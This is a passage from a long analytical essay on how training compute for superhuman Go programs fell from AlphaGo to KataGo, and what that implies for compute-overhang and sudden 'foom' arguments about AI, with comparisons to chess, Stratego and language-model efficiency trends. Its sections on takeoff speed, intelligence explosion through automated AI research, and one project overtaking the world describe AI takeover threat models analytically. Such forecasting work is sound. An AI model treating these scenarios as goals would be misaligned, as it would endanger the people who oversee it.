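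When AlphaGo Zero's three-day run is used on both sides of the comparison, AlphaZero shows no saving. In the 2017 version of its run, AlphaZero would have used about 32 zettaFLOP by update 390,000, compared with AlphaGo Zero's 27. In the 2018 version it would have used about 210, which is eight times AlphaGo Zero's compute rather than an eighth of it. The earlier comparison at AlphaGo Lee's level also showed no saving for the 2017 version.

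Hernandez and Brown caution that the Go result covers a short period and the work of one research group, and say it belongs to a different regime from the image-recognition trend. They say the eightfold fall in compute took a year, which works out as a halving every four months. But dividing 140 zettaFLOP by 4.4 gives 32 zettaFLOP for AlphaZero's whole run. That fits only the 2017 version, which DeepMind presented seven weeks after the AlphaGo Zero paper. The eightfold figure is therefore weak evidence for any rate of progress in Go.

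### How the chosen level changes the answer

In a later study of image recognition, Epoch AI objected that this method depends heavily on the level of performance chosen. An old method can reach an easy level with moderately more compute than a new one, but might need enormously more to reach a hard level, so the new method's advantage looks much larger when the level is hard. Epoch AI found that the choice of level could change the estimated rate of progress about tenfold.

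Hernandez and Brown also tested a second, higher performance level and found a 10-fold saving in four years. That is a halving every 17 months, almost the same as the 16 months they found at the first level. Epoch AI estimates a halving every nine months, but its range of 4 to 25 months includes both figures. The objection therefore casts more doubt on the precision of Hernandez and Brown's result than on its general size.

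In Go, too, the ratio depends on the level of play. KataGo's advantage over Leela Zero shrank from 82-fold at strong club level to fivefold at strong professional level. This is the opposite of the trend Epoch AI describes, partly because of the early bugs in Leela Zero's run. A ratio between two Go programs therefore means little without the level at which it applies, and the factor of 50 applies only at ELF's final strength.

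The measured saving also depends on when the older program stopped training. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the images. Had its developers stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have reported a 30-fold saving instead of 44-fold. ELF's second week of training inflates KataGo's advantage in the same way. Small choices in the new runs can matter even more, since smoothing the learning rate schedule often changed a network's measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

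A ratio between the training compute of two superhuman programs also leaves out the earlier progress that made superhuman play possible. Hernandez and Brown suggest that DQN, DeepMind's 2013 program for Atari games, could easily have needed 1,000 times as much compute or more to reach AlphaGo's level through scaling alone. This is a guess, but the saving it describes is much larger than the one between ELF and KataGo. Most of the reduction in the compute needed for superhuman Go may have come before any program reached that level, when nobody could measure the reduction.

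### What the totals leave out

All these figures cover only final training runs. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) explains that researchers rarely report the compute they use for earlier experiments. Some of it is known for KataGo. The first run took between 130 and 245 GPU-days, and the ten ablation runs took about 400 more if each used the same 20 or so GPUs as the first two days of the main run. Together these match or exceed the main run's 513 GPU-days, not counting Wu's earlier tests or his training on human games.

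DeepMind's research compute is unknown, and counting it could widen or narrow the gap. Hernandez and Brown note that new methods can raise or lower research compute. Some make training less sensitive to its settings, so fewer trial runs are needed, while an automated search for a better network design uses a large amount of compute that isn't counted in the final run.

FLOP counts also don't measure the price of the arithmetic. An 8-bit operation on a TPU counts the same as a 16-bit one on a V100, although it needs simpler circuits. Cheaper chips and cloud services, and programs that keep the chips busier, can lower the cost of training without changing the FLOP count. In DawnBench, a public contest, the cost of training an image-recognition network to a fixed accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in under a year, a factor of 184. The FLOP needed for the same accuracy fell only 10-fold in four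 years.

No such series exists for Go. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* estimates that the three-day run would have cost $3.0 million in rented TPU time, assuming four TPUs per game. With one TPU per game, it would have cost about $750,000. Jang's final run in 2026 cost $3,000, but his program could learn from KataGo, so the difference reflects both cheaper hardware and a much easier task.

The later teams also knew the goal was achievable. DeepMind had to run the experiment to find out whether learning from random play would work, while Facebook's team started with a published method and proof that it did. When the wrongly weighted policy term kept their program at amateur level, AlphaGo Zero's results gave them good reason to look for a mistake in their own code. Without that example, they might have concluded that the method had reached its limit.

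## Does Go support the argument from compute overhang?

The LessWrong forum has hosted much of the debate about compute overhang. Its wiki entry *Computing Overhang* defines the term as a situation in which new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than before. The entry cites *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a 2012 book chapter in which Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon imagined computers getting steadily cheaper while the software for human-level AI remained unwritten. Whoever finally wrote it could then copy it onto a vast number of machines.

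The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed a *hardware overhang* in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary, he also thought that researchers might find one last insight when much else was already in place, and that a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware.

People use the term for three claims that can be true or false separately:

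- Enough hardware exists before anyone knows how to use it.
- The first system that works wastes most of its compute, so later improvements soon cut what it needs.
- Developers can turn such savings into more copies of the system, or a stronger system, on the machines they already own.

None of these is enough to produce a sudden jump in AI capability. The full argument needs something like the following premises:

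1. The hardware for a capability exists before the method does.
2. The method arrives quickly, without a long series of small improvements.
3. Nothing nearly as good is already running on the hardware.
4. The developer can switch a large amount of hardware to the new method in a short time.
5. More copies, or more compute for each copy, greatly increase what the system can do.

### Was enough hardware standing idle?

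In hindsight, the hardware for superhuman Go existed by 2015. KataGo's 2019 training run took about 1.7 zettaFLOP. At the speeds OpenAI assumed for large projects in AlphaGo Fan's time, the 176 GPUs AlphaGo Fan used to play Fan Hui could have done that much arithmetic in five to ten weeks, and the 50 GPUs used to train its networks could have done it in four to eight months.

A single machine could also have played using the trained network. KataGo's 2019 network matches the best human at about 6,000 playouts a move, by Wang and colleagues' ratings, and AlphaGo Fan's eight-GPU machine could have run that many in roughly four to eight seconds. These estimates could easily be off by a factor of two, but even then DeepMind had enough hardware for superhuman Go before AlphaGo played its first professional.

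Hardly anyone had tried to use that much hardware for Go. Just before the Seoul match, Brundage counted 15 to 20 people on DeepMind's team and one or two on Facebook's program Darkforest in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*. He found no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 CPUs. The hardware wasn't used for Go because strong Go programs earned little money and few organisations had a reason to spend much on them.

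This limits what Go can show about more valuable kinds of AI. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objects that Bostrom's overhang requires researchers to leave available hardware unused for long periods, which is especially implausible once an architecture shows promise. DeepMind's behaviour fits this objection. Once AlphaGo worked, the company used thousands of TPUs for its successors, and in Epoch AI's earlier data AlphaGo Zero remained the largest training run of any AI model for almost four years. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a page of research notes, raises the untested question of whether Go would have seen a jump if there had been an economic incentive to improve the programs earlier.

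In DeepMind's tests, more hardware alone raised AlphaGo from an amateur to a professional rating. Brundage suggested that if the same algorithms had arrived 10 or 20 years later, hardware might have taken the program from amateur to superhuman in one jump. Ten or 20 years earlier, the algorithms probably couldn't have produced a superhuman program on any available machine. An overhang grows while the hardware is sufficient but the method is missing, and in Go that period was apparently short.

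### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, measures sudden progress in years by comparing each new record with what the earlier trend would have predicted. Suppose a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by two a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years' worth of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

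The group examined 38 trends, chosen because they seemed likely to contain jumps, and found at least one jump of ten years or more in 20 of them. Ten events produced clear jumps of more than a century. Nuclear weapons, for example, put the energy released per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of its trend. Ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018 contain no jump of ten years or more, and neither does the trend in image recognition, where AlexNet broke the record in 2012.

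AI Impacts has no figure for AlphaGo because Go is not among its 21 completed case studies. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), a page on its wiki, covers only the long-run timing. It estimates that programs took more than 30 years to get from human beginner level to superhuman level, which they reached in 2017.

Whether AlphaGo was early depends on where the trend line starts. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in Go programs and predicted superhuman play in four years. According to Brundage, he was one year off, so AlphaGo was slightly late by that forecast. Progress then slowed, and Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, expected superhuman play to take another decade. Other experts disagreed. Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved one form of poker, told Brundage about a year before the match that it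 would take five years at most.

Programs had also started improving again before DeepMind announced its result. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan on the KGS server in January 2016, reportedly after adding neural networks, and the best version of Darkforest rose two or three dan to 5 dan within months. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years early. A jump of a few years would fall short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, although the jump would be larger if measured against a trend based only on the slow years after 2011.

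He also argued that much of AlphaGo's lead came from hardware, since the version with one GPU would have rated only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen. But AlphaGo gained 557 points from a second GPU, while Darkforest's largest version used 64 GPUs and still played at an amateur level. AlphaGo Fan's networks and search must therefore account for a large part of the difference.

The clearest candidate for a jump caused by a better method is AlphaGo Master, which appeared nine months after the match with Lee Sedol and was rated 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee. In DeepMind's architecture test, two changes to the network had each added about 600 points. If AlphaGo Lee had gained strength from hardware at AlphaGo Fan's rate, it would have needed hundreds of thousands of times as many chips to gain 1,119 points, so no realistic amount of hardware could have given it the same improvement.

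KataGo's reduction in training compute, by contrast, came from several small improvements. None of the six techniques Wu measured reduced compute by more than a factor of 1.65, and some of the ideas had been public since 2015 and 2017. But one developer combined them in about a year, so people who saw only the finished program saw a large gain all at once.

Issawiki raises the same question about DeepMind, which hasn't said how many designs it tried or how good the second-best one was. DeepMind's architecture test shows that intermediate designs were possible, but also that a single change could make a 600-point difference between two of them.

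*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes discontinuous progress from progress that is fast but continuous. AlphaGo went through four versions in two years (Fan, Lee, Master and Zero), which fits the second description better. But the distinction would have made little practical difference to a professional player who had expected humans to stay ahead of computers for another decade.

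### Yudkowsky and Hanson

AlphaGo Zero revived an older disagreement between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson about *foom*, slang for an AI project improving so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world. Hanson expected AI to depend on a lot of accumulated knowledge about each field and on components from many specialised companies, which would make it hard for any single laboratory to get far ahead.

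In his 2017 post for MIRI, Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero counted against this picture. The program had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and become stronger. It also had a simpler design than its predecessor and needed no market of suppliers. In two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. Yudkowsky's own case for foom relied mostly on AI systems that improve themselves, but AlphaGo had gained this quickly without improving itself. He admitted he would have lost money betting against such speed.

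Hanson replied that the dispute concerned one system's abilities across a range of tasks as wide as the world economy. Computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat humans at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and AlphaGo Zero was one more. Most useful software combines many such tools, and programmers spend most of their effort managing the resulting complexity. He therefore thought one new tool was little evidence either way about whether a few simple ideas would be enough for general intelligence.

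The later Go record partly supports both of them. Yudkowsky was right that a program could exceed human play without human knowledge of strategy. But specialised knowledge still helped, even though it wasn't necessary. KataGo's Go-specific techniques cut its training compute by a factor of about 2.6.

Yudkowsky offered two possible reasons why nobody else could simply build AlphaGo Zero: Google's TPUs were not generally available, and DeepMind might have rare expertise in applying existing ideas such as residual networks. Neither obstacle kept others out for long. Facebook's ELF prototype, trained on GPUs, could beat top professionals by April 2018, six months after the AlphaGo Zero paper. But DeepMind had published its method, and a laboratory that kept such a method secret might stay ahead much longer.

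AlphaGo Zero also seriously complicates the overhang argument. It is the most striking example of a program that ran on little hardware, but its training run was one of the largest of its time.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says he might change his mind if he saw examples of big, lumpy innovations that made a large difference to a system's performance, and in particular evidence of important differences in architecture between human and primate brains. DeepMind's architecture test arguably shows a lumpy innovation of this kind, but only in Go, and Hanson's doubts are about broad ability. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, later commented on a forum copy of the MIRI post that much of what it says about AlphaGo Zero also applied to the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3.

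### Does a slightly worse version come first?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one. The slightly worse one will already have changed the world, so the better one will make less of a difference.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* applies similar reasoning to overhang in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human. In one version of the argument, finding a design takes much more compute than training the system, and training takes much more than running it. A developer who has just trained the first AGI would therefore own enough hardware to run a huge number of copies.

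AI Impacts answers that nearly all software is expensive to create and cheap to copy, yet this doesn't cause jumps. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but on each one it replaces one that was only slightly worse. Copying can therefore only amplify a jump that has some other cause.

If AlphaZero needed four TPUs for a match, as AlphaGo Zero did, the 5,000 TPUs that generated its training games could have run 1,250 copies as soon as training ended. But those chips were already playing Go throughout the run with slightly weaker versions of the same network, so on DeepMind's own machines the final network replaced one that was nearly as good.

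Players outside DeepMind saw no such gradual replacement in 2015. The best programs they could buy or download still needed a handicap against professionals, while AlphaGo Fan beat a professional 5–0 without one. Yudkowsky has said that AlphaGo should have surprised anyone who held Christiano's view, but Christiano disputes this.

In a passage that Issawiki quotes, Yudkowsky argues that an earlier system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the later system's ability. He writes that AlphaGo added only a little to existing AI technology, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". Its technical ancestors had similar designs but were much weaker at Go.

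For example, Facebook gave the policy term the wrong weight in one version of ELF, and that version stalled at amateur level. It had nearly the same code as the superhuman version and needed the same kind of hardware.

Christiano's claim therefore holds better for a series of working programs than for a series of ideas. Each AlphaGo version had a weaker predecessor, but a predecessor missing one important component can be much weaker.

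### The cheap programs came after the expensive ones

Within 19 months of AlphaGo Lee's match against Lee Sedol in Seoul, DeepMind had AlphaGo Zero playing on four chips, apparently of the same generation as the 48 that AlphaGo Lee used. Those 48 chips could therefore have run twelve copies of AlphaGo Zero, each far stronger than the program that beat Lee. This is the clearest support in the history of computer Go for the claim that a first working system uses more compute than it needs.

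DeepMind may have reduced the compute needed during play partly by using more compute in training, since extra training can replace search. AlphaGo Lee's training compute is unknown, so nobody can say how much of the reduction came from a better method and how much from more training.

Training compute fell later, when Wu trained KataGo to surpass ELF using fewer than 30 of his employer's GPUs. In a February 2019 post on Jane Street's blog, he wrote that anyone with a few GPUs could now train a program from scratch to amateur dan level in as little as a day or two.

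But KataGo cut the compute needed only after other programs had reached the same strength. ELF OpenGo was already public, and one of Leela Zero's networks was about as strong as KataGo's June 2019 network. For a Go player looking for an analysis program, KataGo fits AI Impacts' example of the audio player well. It made training a superhuman program affordable for many more people, but it did not immediately raise the highest level of play.

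A larger jump would have required someone to run the efficient method on the largest available set of machines, and nobody did that in Go. By the same conversion as before, the strongest KataGo network of 2023 had taken about 50 zettaFLOP to train, less than a sixth of AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run, and this was spread over years of volunteers' computer time. DeepMind had retired AlphaGo from competition in 2017, and no company had much to gain from using thousands of chips to train a stronger Go program. The history of Go therefore can't show how quickly a wealthy developer would adopt a 50-fold reduction in compute, or how much stronger its system would become. Developers competing for large revenues would probably adopt it much sooner.

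### What a 50-fold saving buys on the same chips

Suppose a company owns 2,000 V100s, the number Facebook used for ELF's self-play. It trains a network of ELF's strength in 13.5 days with the old method. The company then learns a method that needs one-fiftieth of the compute, and it buys no more chips.

| How the company uses its GPUs | Result | Gain in playing strength |
|---|---|---|
| More training runs | 50 networks in 13.5 days | None |
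| Faster training | One network in 6.5 hours at best | None |
| One larger run | One network with 50 times the effective compute | Perhaps 850 Elo |

Training 50 networks of equal strength is useful mainly for experiments. The company could test 50 variations at once and perhaps find another improvement. If it only wants more players, it has no reason to train again, because it can copy a finished network for free.

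The number of copies the company can run depends on the compute needed for play, which doesn't necessarily fall when training compute does. ELF's and KataGo's final networks were the same size, so each evaluation took about the same arithmetic. KataGo led by 69 to 96 Elo points in their matches, and doubling the search was worth about 150, so KataGo could have matched ELF with roughly two-thirds of the search. The company could therefore run about one and a half times as many players of ELF's strength, even though training took only a fiftieth of the compute.

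Training also wouldn't really finish in 6.5 hours. The network has to learn from games before it can produce better ones, which limits how much work the chips can do in parallel. Adding chips produces more games at each stage of learning, but it doesn't shorten each game. A game in Facebook's set-up took around an hour. With KataGo's smaller searches, it might take 8 to 15 minutes, so each worker would complete only a few dozen games in a row in that time.

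The 850-point figure for the larger run assumes that Go follows the rate Jones measured in Hex, about 500 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. The company could get a similar gain by searching more during play. Wang and colleagues estimated that the 2019 network gained 834 points when its search grew from 1,600 to 80,000 visits, which is also a factor of 50.

An 850-point lead is large enough that the stronger program would lose only about one game in 134. But the same lead is worth only two to four handicap stones, judging by DeepMind's comparisons of its own versions, in which three stones matched a gap of 600 points in one case and 1,119 in another. The program would not be 50 times as good by either measure. Strength rises with the logarithm of compute over this range, so the first doubling adds as much strength as the sixth, which uses 32 times as much additional compute.

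More compute can also leave a particular weakness almost unchanged. Against the ring attack, KataGo gained only about 40 Elo points for each doubling of its search. Even if its search increased 50-fold from 4,096 visits a move, it would still lose about nine games in ten.

Extra copies of a program could matter much more in other kinds of work than in Go. Fifty copies of KataGo can review 50 games in the time one copy takes to review one, but they can't choose a single move 50 times as well. Muehlhauser and Salamon had in mind programs that could do the work of people, and Go doesn't test their argument that a large population of such copies might divide up research or run many businesses.

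### Recent arguments for a sudden jump

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI that learns like the brain might work, defended the idea of a sudden jump in AI capabilities in his 2025 *Foom & Doom* posts. He expects human-level AI to come from a new approach rather than today's language models. He thinks this approach could go from unimpressive results to superhuman intelligence with very little further research, and would need much less compute than current systems.

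AI Impacts had already replied to a general form of this argument on its page *Likelihood of discontinuous progress*. The group concedes that a simple and valuable method might arrive in one or a few steps, each bringing a large gain. But it argues that large jumps are rare even though society has invented many simple things, so anyone who believes in one algorithm for intelligence has to explain why intelligence would be different. The group would find the argument compelling if there were strong reasons to think that intelligence is unusually simple and evidence that simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

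Go provides some evidence for Byrnes's side. AlphaGo Zero's method can be described briefly, and a program that used it went from random moves to surpassing AlphaGo Lee in 36 hours. Once the method worked, outsiders reduced the compute it needed within two years. But DeepMind had already built three strong versions before AlphaGo Zero and needed a very large machine to train it, so it did not go from an unimpressive prototype to superhuman play on modest hardware. KataGo became superhuman on modest hardware only because Wu could start from a published method that others had shown to work.

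A jump could also happen if the savings were found faster. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that if AI systems automate AI research, feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns and greatly accelerate progress. The jump wouldn't have to come from one new method. The objection that people needed years to discover KataGo's modest improvements would be much weaker if automated researchers could find a similar set in weeks.

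Jang's AutoGo project gives an early indication of how this might work, although people still had to choose most of the important questions for Claude. Hardware would also limit the research. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues that, for this reason, testing and tuning would take considerable time even for a capable AI. Wu's experience suggests that this limit is real. An automated researcher with his 28 GPUs would have needed about two weeks for his ten ablation runs, however quickly it could think of the next idea.

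## Whether other games and language models show the same fall

### Chess on a 1994 processor

In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, calculates that the modern chess engine Stockfish would need only a 486-DX4, a 100-megahertz PC processor from 1994, to match Deep Blue's rating. He estimates that better chess software reduced the compute needed by a factor of 100, equivalent to about ten years of hardware progress.

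Chess had an overhang too, since the processor was on sale three years before the match. But chess software improved much more slowly than Go software. If the hundredfold gain built up over the 23 years between Deep Blue's match and Hippke's test, the compute needed halved about every three and a half years. In Go, the compute needed for a superhuman move probably fell by a factor of thousands in the seven years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

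Hippke's result slightly overstates what an old PC could do. In the comments on *Measuring hardware overhang*, he confirmed that he had given Stockfish 1 GB of memory, which a 486 could use in principle but almost no PC of the time had. Paul Christiano asked him for the reverse test, an old engine on a modern computer. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke writes that he searched a large rating list for such a test and found none. The list includes Fritz 5.32, a program from 1997, but only on old hardware, so the list's ratings combine progress in software and hardware.

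Neural-network chess engines are less suited to slow hardware than conventional ones, according to Hippke. The Go figures suggest that the reason may be how much computation each evaluation takes. One evaluation by KataGo's final 2019 network takes 17 billion FLOP. Even if a 1994 PC with a 486 processor could do one operation per clock cycle, which it couldn't, a single evaluation would take nearly three minutes. The networks that transformed Go would therefore have been useless on that PC. More generally, a better method may need a minimum amount of hardware to be useful.

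These figures cover only the compute used to play. The closest evidence from chess on training compute is Braun's 2026 program, which reused several of KataGo's techniques, but Braun didn't measure how much compute each one saved.

### Stratego for a few thousand dollars

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and learns the type of an opposing piece only when it battles one of their own. Whoever captures the opponent's flag wins. The pieces can be arranged in more than 10^33 ways, and AlphaGo's kind of search doesn't work well when so much of the position is hidden.

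DeepMind's Stratego project DeepNash, published in 2022, used computation worth millions of dollars, and its program remained weaker than the best humans, according to Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. Their program, Ataraxos, won 15 of 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with four draws and one loss. The series lasted three weeks, so Niemeijer had time to look for weaknesses, while Ataraxos did not adapt to him.

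Ataraxos trained from scratch in a week on 16 H100 GPUs. A second network, which predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, trained for four days on four more H100s. Together they used 128 GPU-days, and the team puts the total cost at a few thousand dollars. An H100 is rated at about eight times the speed of the V100s KataGo used, so training took roughly twice the compute of KataGo's 2019 main run.

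| Self-play training | Ataraxos as a fraction of DeepNash |
|---|---|
| Compute cost | 1/500 |
| Games played | 1/30 |
| Training examples | 1/100 |

The smaller number of games accounts for a factor of 30. The remaining factor of about 17 must come from cheaper computation per game. Ataraxos picks its self-play moves directly from its network and searches only in real matches. The team also wrote a simulator that runs the games on GPUs.

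Other changes helped the program learn more from each game. In games with hidden information, self-play can cycle, with each new strategy beating the last one but losing to an older one. To prevent this, Ataraxos makes large changes early in training while a penalty pulls it strongly towards random play, then reduces both over time. It also trains only on moves that seem much better or worse than expected, which made each round of training about 2.5 times as fast and, to the team's surprise, improved the final program.

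Ataraxos's developers reported the factor of 500 themselves. It compares costs, so it may include savings from newer chips. But Ataraxos is also stronger than the program it is compared with, so the saving at equal strength would be larger.

Stratego is in one respect a clearer case of overhang than Go, because Ataraxos was the first superhuman Stratego program, whereas KataGo reached a level that more expensive programs had already reached. DeepMind had already spent about 500 times as much on DeepNash, which fell short of that level, so it lacked the method. Sokota and colleagues used modest university hardware, so their result doesn't show how much stronger the same method would become with DeepNash's budget.

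In the two-player version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, the same method beat the previous best result with about a hundredth of the compute.

### How quickly language models need less compute

Researchers compare language models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, because they can't use a match to determine which model is better. They then estimate how much the training compute needed for a given score falls each year.

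The usual starting point is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers models from 2012 to 2023 and finds a threefold fall per year. Individual benchmarks are a poor basis for such long comparisons, because new models soon get nearly every question right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 38 benchmarks and 179 models on one scale. They describe a model's capability C as

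C = k · ln F + b

where F is its training compute in FLOP, k the benefit of more compute, and b the quality of its algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama series, since models of one generation share the same training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same gain from compute alone, a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much.

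This estimate is very uncertain because it depends heavily on k. If extra compute helps less, better methods must explain more of the progress. The first two Llama generations give central estimates of four and five times a year, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. Including statistical error, the range is 1 to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model falls. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, it tracks the least compute any model had used to reach that score. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median fall is 16-fold a year. An average that gives more weight to the scores the author trusts most is about 60-fold.

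Some of these trends rest on very little data. The trend for a score of 50 uses two models released five weeks apart and gives a twofold fall per year. The trend for 45 covers less than seven months and gives a 30,000-fold fall. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that the high result came from two models that used unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Without them, the average dropped to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic still thought the method unreliable, but forecast a fall of about 13-fold over the following year for one score.

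Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares these studies and adds its author's own guess.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Initial training on text, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues | The most capable models | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 |
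| Epoch AI | All training, author's guess | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

The range for MIRI's post is its author's forecast for the next year, for which his central guess is 20.

KataGo's 50-fold reduction in compute relative to ELF came about 20 months after the AlphaGo Zero paper, which is a rate of roughly tenfold a year. If we exclude the parts of that reduction due to ELF's unnecessarily long run and to Go-specific techniques, the rate is about fourfold a year. Both rates are within the range of estimates for language models. But KataGo's next run, in 2020, was only 1.5 to 2 times as efficient, so Go didn't keep up this pace.

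The cost of using a language model corresponds to playing compute in Go. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) find that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. To estimate how much of this comes from better algorithms, they compare only open models, where developers' profit margins matter less, and remove the fall in hardware prices. That leaves a fall of about threefold a year. The price of running the most advanced models, however, rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because these models are getting larger and using more computation on each answer.

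### Why catching up takes less compute than leading

Later Go teams knew that their goal was achievable and could copy a working method. Language model developers who follow the leader have the same advantages.

They can also learn from the finished model. In *distillation*, a small model trains on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with only 3% of its training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT needed to learn from. Jang's Go program also had an existing model to learn from, since it could train against KataGo.

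The compute needed to catch up can therefore fall very quickly even if the leading developer gets no more capability from the same compute. KataGo's saving over ELF also measures how much less compute it took to catch up, but KataGo learned from its own games, so the figure doesn't omit compute used to train a teacher.

Much of KataGo's efficiency came from its data, and better data probably explains much of the progress in language models too. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, would be about a million times as efficient as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. According to the Epoch AI essay, algorithms can't easily explain such a gain, since the two models have fairly similar designs. Developers now filter their training text carefully and use other models to write some of it.

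### Savings that appear only at large scale

A technique may save much more compute in a large training run than in a small one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argue that this explains most of the gains in language models' training efficiency. Earlier work had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed modern techniques from small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Adding published estimates for techniques they hadn't tested still left the total below 100-fold.

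They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a harder one. If the trend held up to 13 zettaFLOP, the study's figure for the typical notable model of 2023, an early transformer would have a 352-fold advantage. The second technique whose benefit grew with scale, a better division of compute between the size of the network and the amount of text, was worth a factor of 3.7. Everything else they counted contributed a further factor of about 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to roughly 3,400, well short of 22,000.

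The large numbers are extrapolations. As Epoch AI notes, the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and less than 10^17 for LSTMs, while the conclusions extend to 10^23 FLOP. The trend could change between those scales. The study also leaves out most improvements in data and in the later stages of training.

If the argument is right, developers with large machines have gained far more from new algorithms than those with small ones. But KataGo's techniques were useful to someone with fewer than 30 GPUs, and its measured advantage over Leela Zero shrank as the programs got stronger. At least one technique, global pooling, did depend on scale. It slowed learning at the very start and helped only later, so Wu would have rejected it after a short enough test.

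The language-model experiments also suggest that Wu's figure of 9.1, the product of the gains from his six techniques, may overstate their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from their individual changes and got 21.7, but all the changes together gave only 7.9. If KataGo's techniques overlap in the same way, they explain less of its 50-fold reduction in compute than Wu's figure suggests.

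### How much compute the discoveries took

An overhang is more dangerous if someone with little hardware can discover the missing method. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) added up the compute used for experiments in the original papers on 36 techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, with a separate total for each technique.

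The experiments in the transformer paper took 0.04 zettaFLOP, about a fortieth of KataGo's main run, on a single machine with eight GPUs. A quarter of the 36 techniques needed almost no training compute, mostly because they perform the same calculation more efficiently. Barnett estimates that researchers could have developed about half of the techniques with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100s.

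These totals leave out failed ideas and later tests at larger scale. For techniques that did need substantial compute, the amount needed also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continued, a typical technique of this kind would take 1,000 zettaFLOP by 2028.

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a University of Chicago team, reports that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, which is less reassuring for small laboratories. The two findings are compatible if inventing a technique takes little compute but proving its value takes a lot. Eight GPUs were enough to build a transformer in 2017, but not to show how large its advantage would become in training runs thousands of times bigger. A technique discovered with little compute may therefore go unused until someone with far more takes the risk of trying it.

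### Who benefits from a saving

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two results of falling compute requirements. In the *access effect*, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. In the *performance effect*, each developer gets a better model for the same money. They write performance p as

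p = f(h(i))

where i is the money invested, h(i) the number of operations it buys, and f(h(i)) the performance those operations produce. Cheaper chips raise h and better algorithms raise f.

Image recognition is an example of the access effect. Training a model to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But the developers with the most money can use the same improvements, so by the time a small company reaches an ability that only the largest one had, the largest usually has a more capable model. Pilz and colleagues expect the leaders to keep their advantage unless performance reaches a ceiling, either because a task has a best possible score or because further improvement has little use.

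KataGo shows a strong access effect. ELF trained on 2,000 GPUs, and KataGo matched its strength with fewer than 30. The performance effect was weaker because the richest developers had stopped competing, and mainly volunteers used the better methods to build stronger programs. Go programs still improve with more compute, but further gains may be of little use to most players, because a program that can already correct a professional's moves is good enough for them.

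Developers of language models have not stopped, and their recent releases show both effects. Epoch AI rates models on its Capabilities Index, which uses Ho and colleagues' method with a different scale. Some developers release *open-weight* models, whose trained networks anyone can download, while others keep theirs closed.

| Model | Release | Weights | Index | Training compute, zettaFLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
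| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 150.0 | 66,000 |
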